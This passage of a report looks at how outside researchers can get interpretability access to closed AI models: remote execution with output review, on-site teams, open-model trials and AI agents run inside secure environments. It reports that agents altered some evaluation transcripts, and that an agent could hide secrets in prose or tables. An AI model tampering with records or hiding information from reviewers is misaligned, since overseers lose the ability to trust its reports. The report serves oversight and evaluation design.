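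Small secrets could still get out. A table with 80 rows reveals that the model has 80 layers, although the developer could hide this by reporting ten evenly spaced depths. A password also fits in 67 bytes, and a researcher's code could disguise it as a list of accuracies. To prevent this, the developer's own program should calculate the figures from her probe. Tlaie and Farrell also suggest adding random noise to results. This protects individual records, but it could hide the small differences between layers that a researcher is looking for.

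The nearest working examples are the German job system for employment data and NDIF, the service for open models, but neither protects a secret model. OpenMined's software has had some use with AI developers, but Beers and Toner point out that in all its deployments when they wrote, the owner could approve or refuse every question. They suggest that legislators require access for important projects that an owner would rather decline. Automatic release would also help a little, because a developer that had approved a type of table in advance could not withhold a particular table because it was embarrassing.

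### Working at the developer's site

A researcher working at the developer's premises can use the real model under supervision and settle a reviewer's question in a short conversation. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this format because the developer keeps full control over access to the weights. But in 2025 they did not consider it feasible as a general system, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments might treat foreign inspectors as intruders or spies.

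Until such a body exists, they recommend voluntary visits and remote evaluations with several layers of protection, including secure enclaves, strict limits on each person's permissions, network connections too slow for large thefts to be easy, and logs that nobody can alter. They consider enclaves the most promising way to protect the model and the test material, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. The later test of Gemini showed that an enclave can work for at least one closed commercial model.

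Developers have since let in several outside teams, with mixed results. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. The investigators had access to records but not to the main model, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. Brookings makes the general point in the title of its 2026 piece, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*.

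OpenAI began a more ambitious arrangement in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

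Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they could access. They would investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. This includes whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work.

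That right soon became important. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in a way that might prevent a definitive finding.

METR's work at Anthropic, which ended in a heavily redacted assessment, is the nearest real case of quick access followed by strict review. Neither METR's assessment nor Apollo's pilot is mainly an interpretability project. They are good evidence that outsiders can work inside a developer for months, but they offer little evidence of how quickly a reviewer would clear a probe or a list of features.

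A team on site can also start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Starting earlier would also let an interpretability researcher look for hypotheses in early versions and use the days before release to test them.

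On-site work takes up a lot of the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Supervision barely slows the researcher down if the supervisor only watches her work, but requiring approval for each command brings back the delay she travelled to avoid.

### Exploring on open models first

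A researcher can do much of her early exploration on an open model at her own desk, without affecting the closed model's security. Methods often carry over to larger models. For example, Tlaie and Farrell note that researchers have scaled sparse autoencoders up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Particular findings may not carry over, because the closed model may represent truthfulness at a different depth, in several places or not at all, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. She should treat any finding from the open model as a hypothesis, and keep some quick access to the closed one in case the first test fails.

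### Sending in an AI agent

An AI agent could run the whole cycle inside the secure environment. The researcher would supply a question, tools, a list of permitted operations and a spending limit. The agent would run an experiment, read the result and choose the next experiment, perhaps hundreds of times. It would then submit one report, so a chain of 50 dependent steps would need one output review instead of 50.

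OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own researchers' use of coding agents, measures how well agents handle this kind of work. The table gives its estimates as reported by EconoTimes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Research task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March |
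| Would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October 2026, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Suppose an investigation consists of three tasks in a row, each taking a person two to four hours. If the agent has a 46% chance of completing each one and the chances are independent, it will complete all three about 10% of the time (0.46³). Ten copies working separately would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one complete investigation, but someone would have to work out which of the ten results to believe. This model is pessimistic in some ways, because an agent can notice a failure and try again, and the success rate for these tasks doubled in seven months.

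The 25% figure is a concern for interpretability because reading and changing activations involves the code that runs the model. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the agent tested tools for patching, steering and training probes. The spending limit also matters, since Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' use of coding agents costs up to $23,000 a day.

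A single report is harder to review than a table of accuracies. The reviewer has to check that it contains no secrets, and an agent that has had access to the weights could hide information in ordinary prose. A strict format with short text fields would make hiding information harder. The reviewer should also confirm that the agent used only permitted operations and sent nothing out by another route.

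The researcher needs to make different checks because she hasn't watched the work. She needs to know how many experiments the agent ran, including those it left out of its conclusions. She should choose the main experiment herself and have the custodian run it again from the saved code on new examples. She should also ask for a random sample of the model's replies, since the replies exposed the mistake in the invented study of truthfulness.

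Neither of them should rely on the agent's own account. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, according to Henry. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. The environment should therefore record every command and result in a log that the agent can't edit. If the agent runs on the model under investigation, or a closely related one, the researcher should have a different model repeat at least part of the work.

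Anthropic already uses auditing agents on its own models, and they did much better when researchers combined the findings of many copies. An outsider's agent would need the same access to internals, and the developer would have to treat it as a very fast insider. Agents are currently best suited to wide searches with many starting points, where a failed run wastes only computing time and a person can test the most promising result.

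### What a researcher can carry out in her head

Developers have a serious objection to letting a researcher see results freely, because she can remember what she saw even if output review stops her from taking files out. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass on such knowledge. In the worst case, which Hurel and colleagues call "capability reconstruction", someone learns enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one.

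The risk of capability reconstruction depends on what the researcher can see. In their ratings, it is low for ordinary queries, medium for reading internals, and high for access to training data and methods. Many interpretability experiments require activations but no training data, so a developer can allow them while withholding the information most useful to a competitor. The objection is stronger for audits that depend on training data, as the successful hidden-objective audits did.

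Developers can also limit what each researcher learns. Charnock and colleagues list controls from other industries, such as accounts that show people only what their role requires, temporary logins, escorts and records of every file opened. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Similarly, a researcher who had studied one developer's newest model might agree not to work on a rival's model for a year. This would make projects harder to staff, because few people have the necessary skills.

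Contracts can address some of the remaining risks. Tlaie and Farrell recommend confidentiality clauses with clear penalties, and training in how to handle secrets, as long as neither weakens protection for whistleblowers. Developers already rely on similar promises from their own staff, who see far more than outside researchers would and may leave for a competitor.

None of this can make a researcher forget a clever design she has noticed in the activations. Slow review can't either, because she knows a result once a reviewer releases it, however long she waited. The objection is therefore a good reason to restrict which internals she may see, but a weak reason to delay results she will be allowed to see anyway.

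### Matching the work to an arrangement

Many projects will need more than one row of this table.

| Work | Arrangement | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running a published probe or a fixed test | Remote execution with human review, in one batch | Small corrections need a full new review |
| Testing a prediction written in advance | The same, with test material held back until she commits | She keeps asking to change the prediction |
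| Debugging | An open or mock model outside, with automatic error messages from the real one | Code that works outside keeps failing inside |
| Searching for a hypothesis | Standing approval and live work, with review of exports only | She asks the model more questions and looks at its internals less |
| Following up an anomaly | Reserved hours in a live session, or automatic release of routine results | Her notes fill with oddities that nobody has investigated |
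| A wide search with many starting points | AI agents inside, with one report | Nobody can reproduce the main finding from the log |
| Studying risks during training or internal use | A team at the developer's site | The developer narrows the scope after work begins |

The researcher can spot most of these signs early by comparing her log with her plan each week. Suppose she planned nine dependent steps in 20 days and has finished two by day 10. Asking for more time may not help if the developer's release date is fixed. She could ask for live access for the remaining steps, add common results to the automatic list, or drop the exploratory part and report only on the tests she specified in advance.

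Before she starts, she should settle what happens if the developer won't change anything. Brundage and colleagues recommend a quick route for taking disputes to senior staff and an independent mediator. They also recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. A right like Apollo's to describe the limits of its access also helps, because readers can then tell whether an auditor found no problem or had no chance to look for one.
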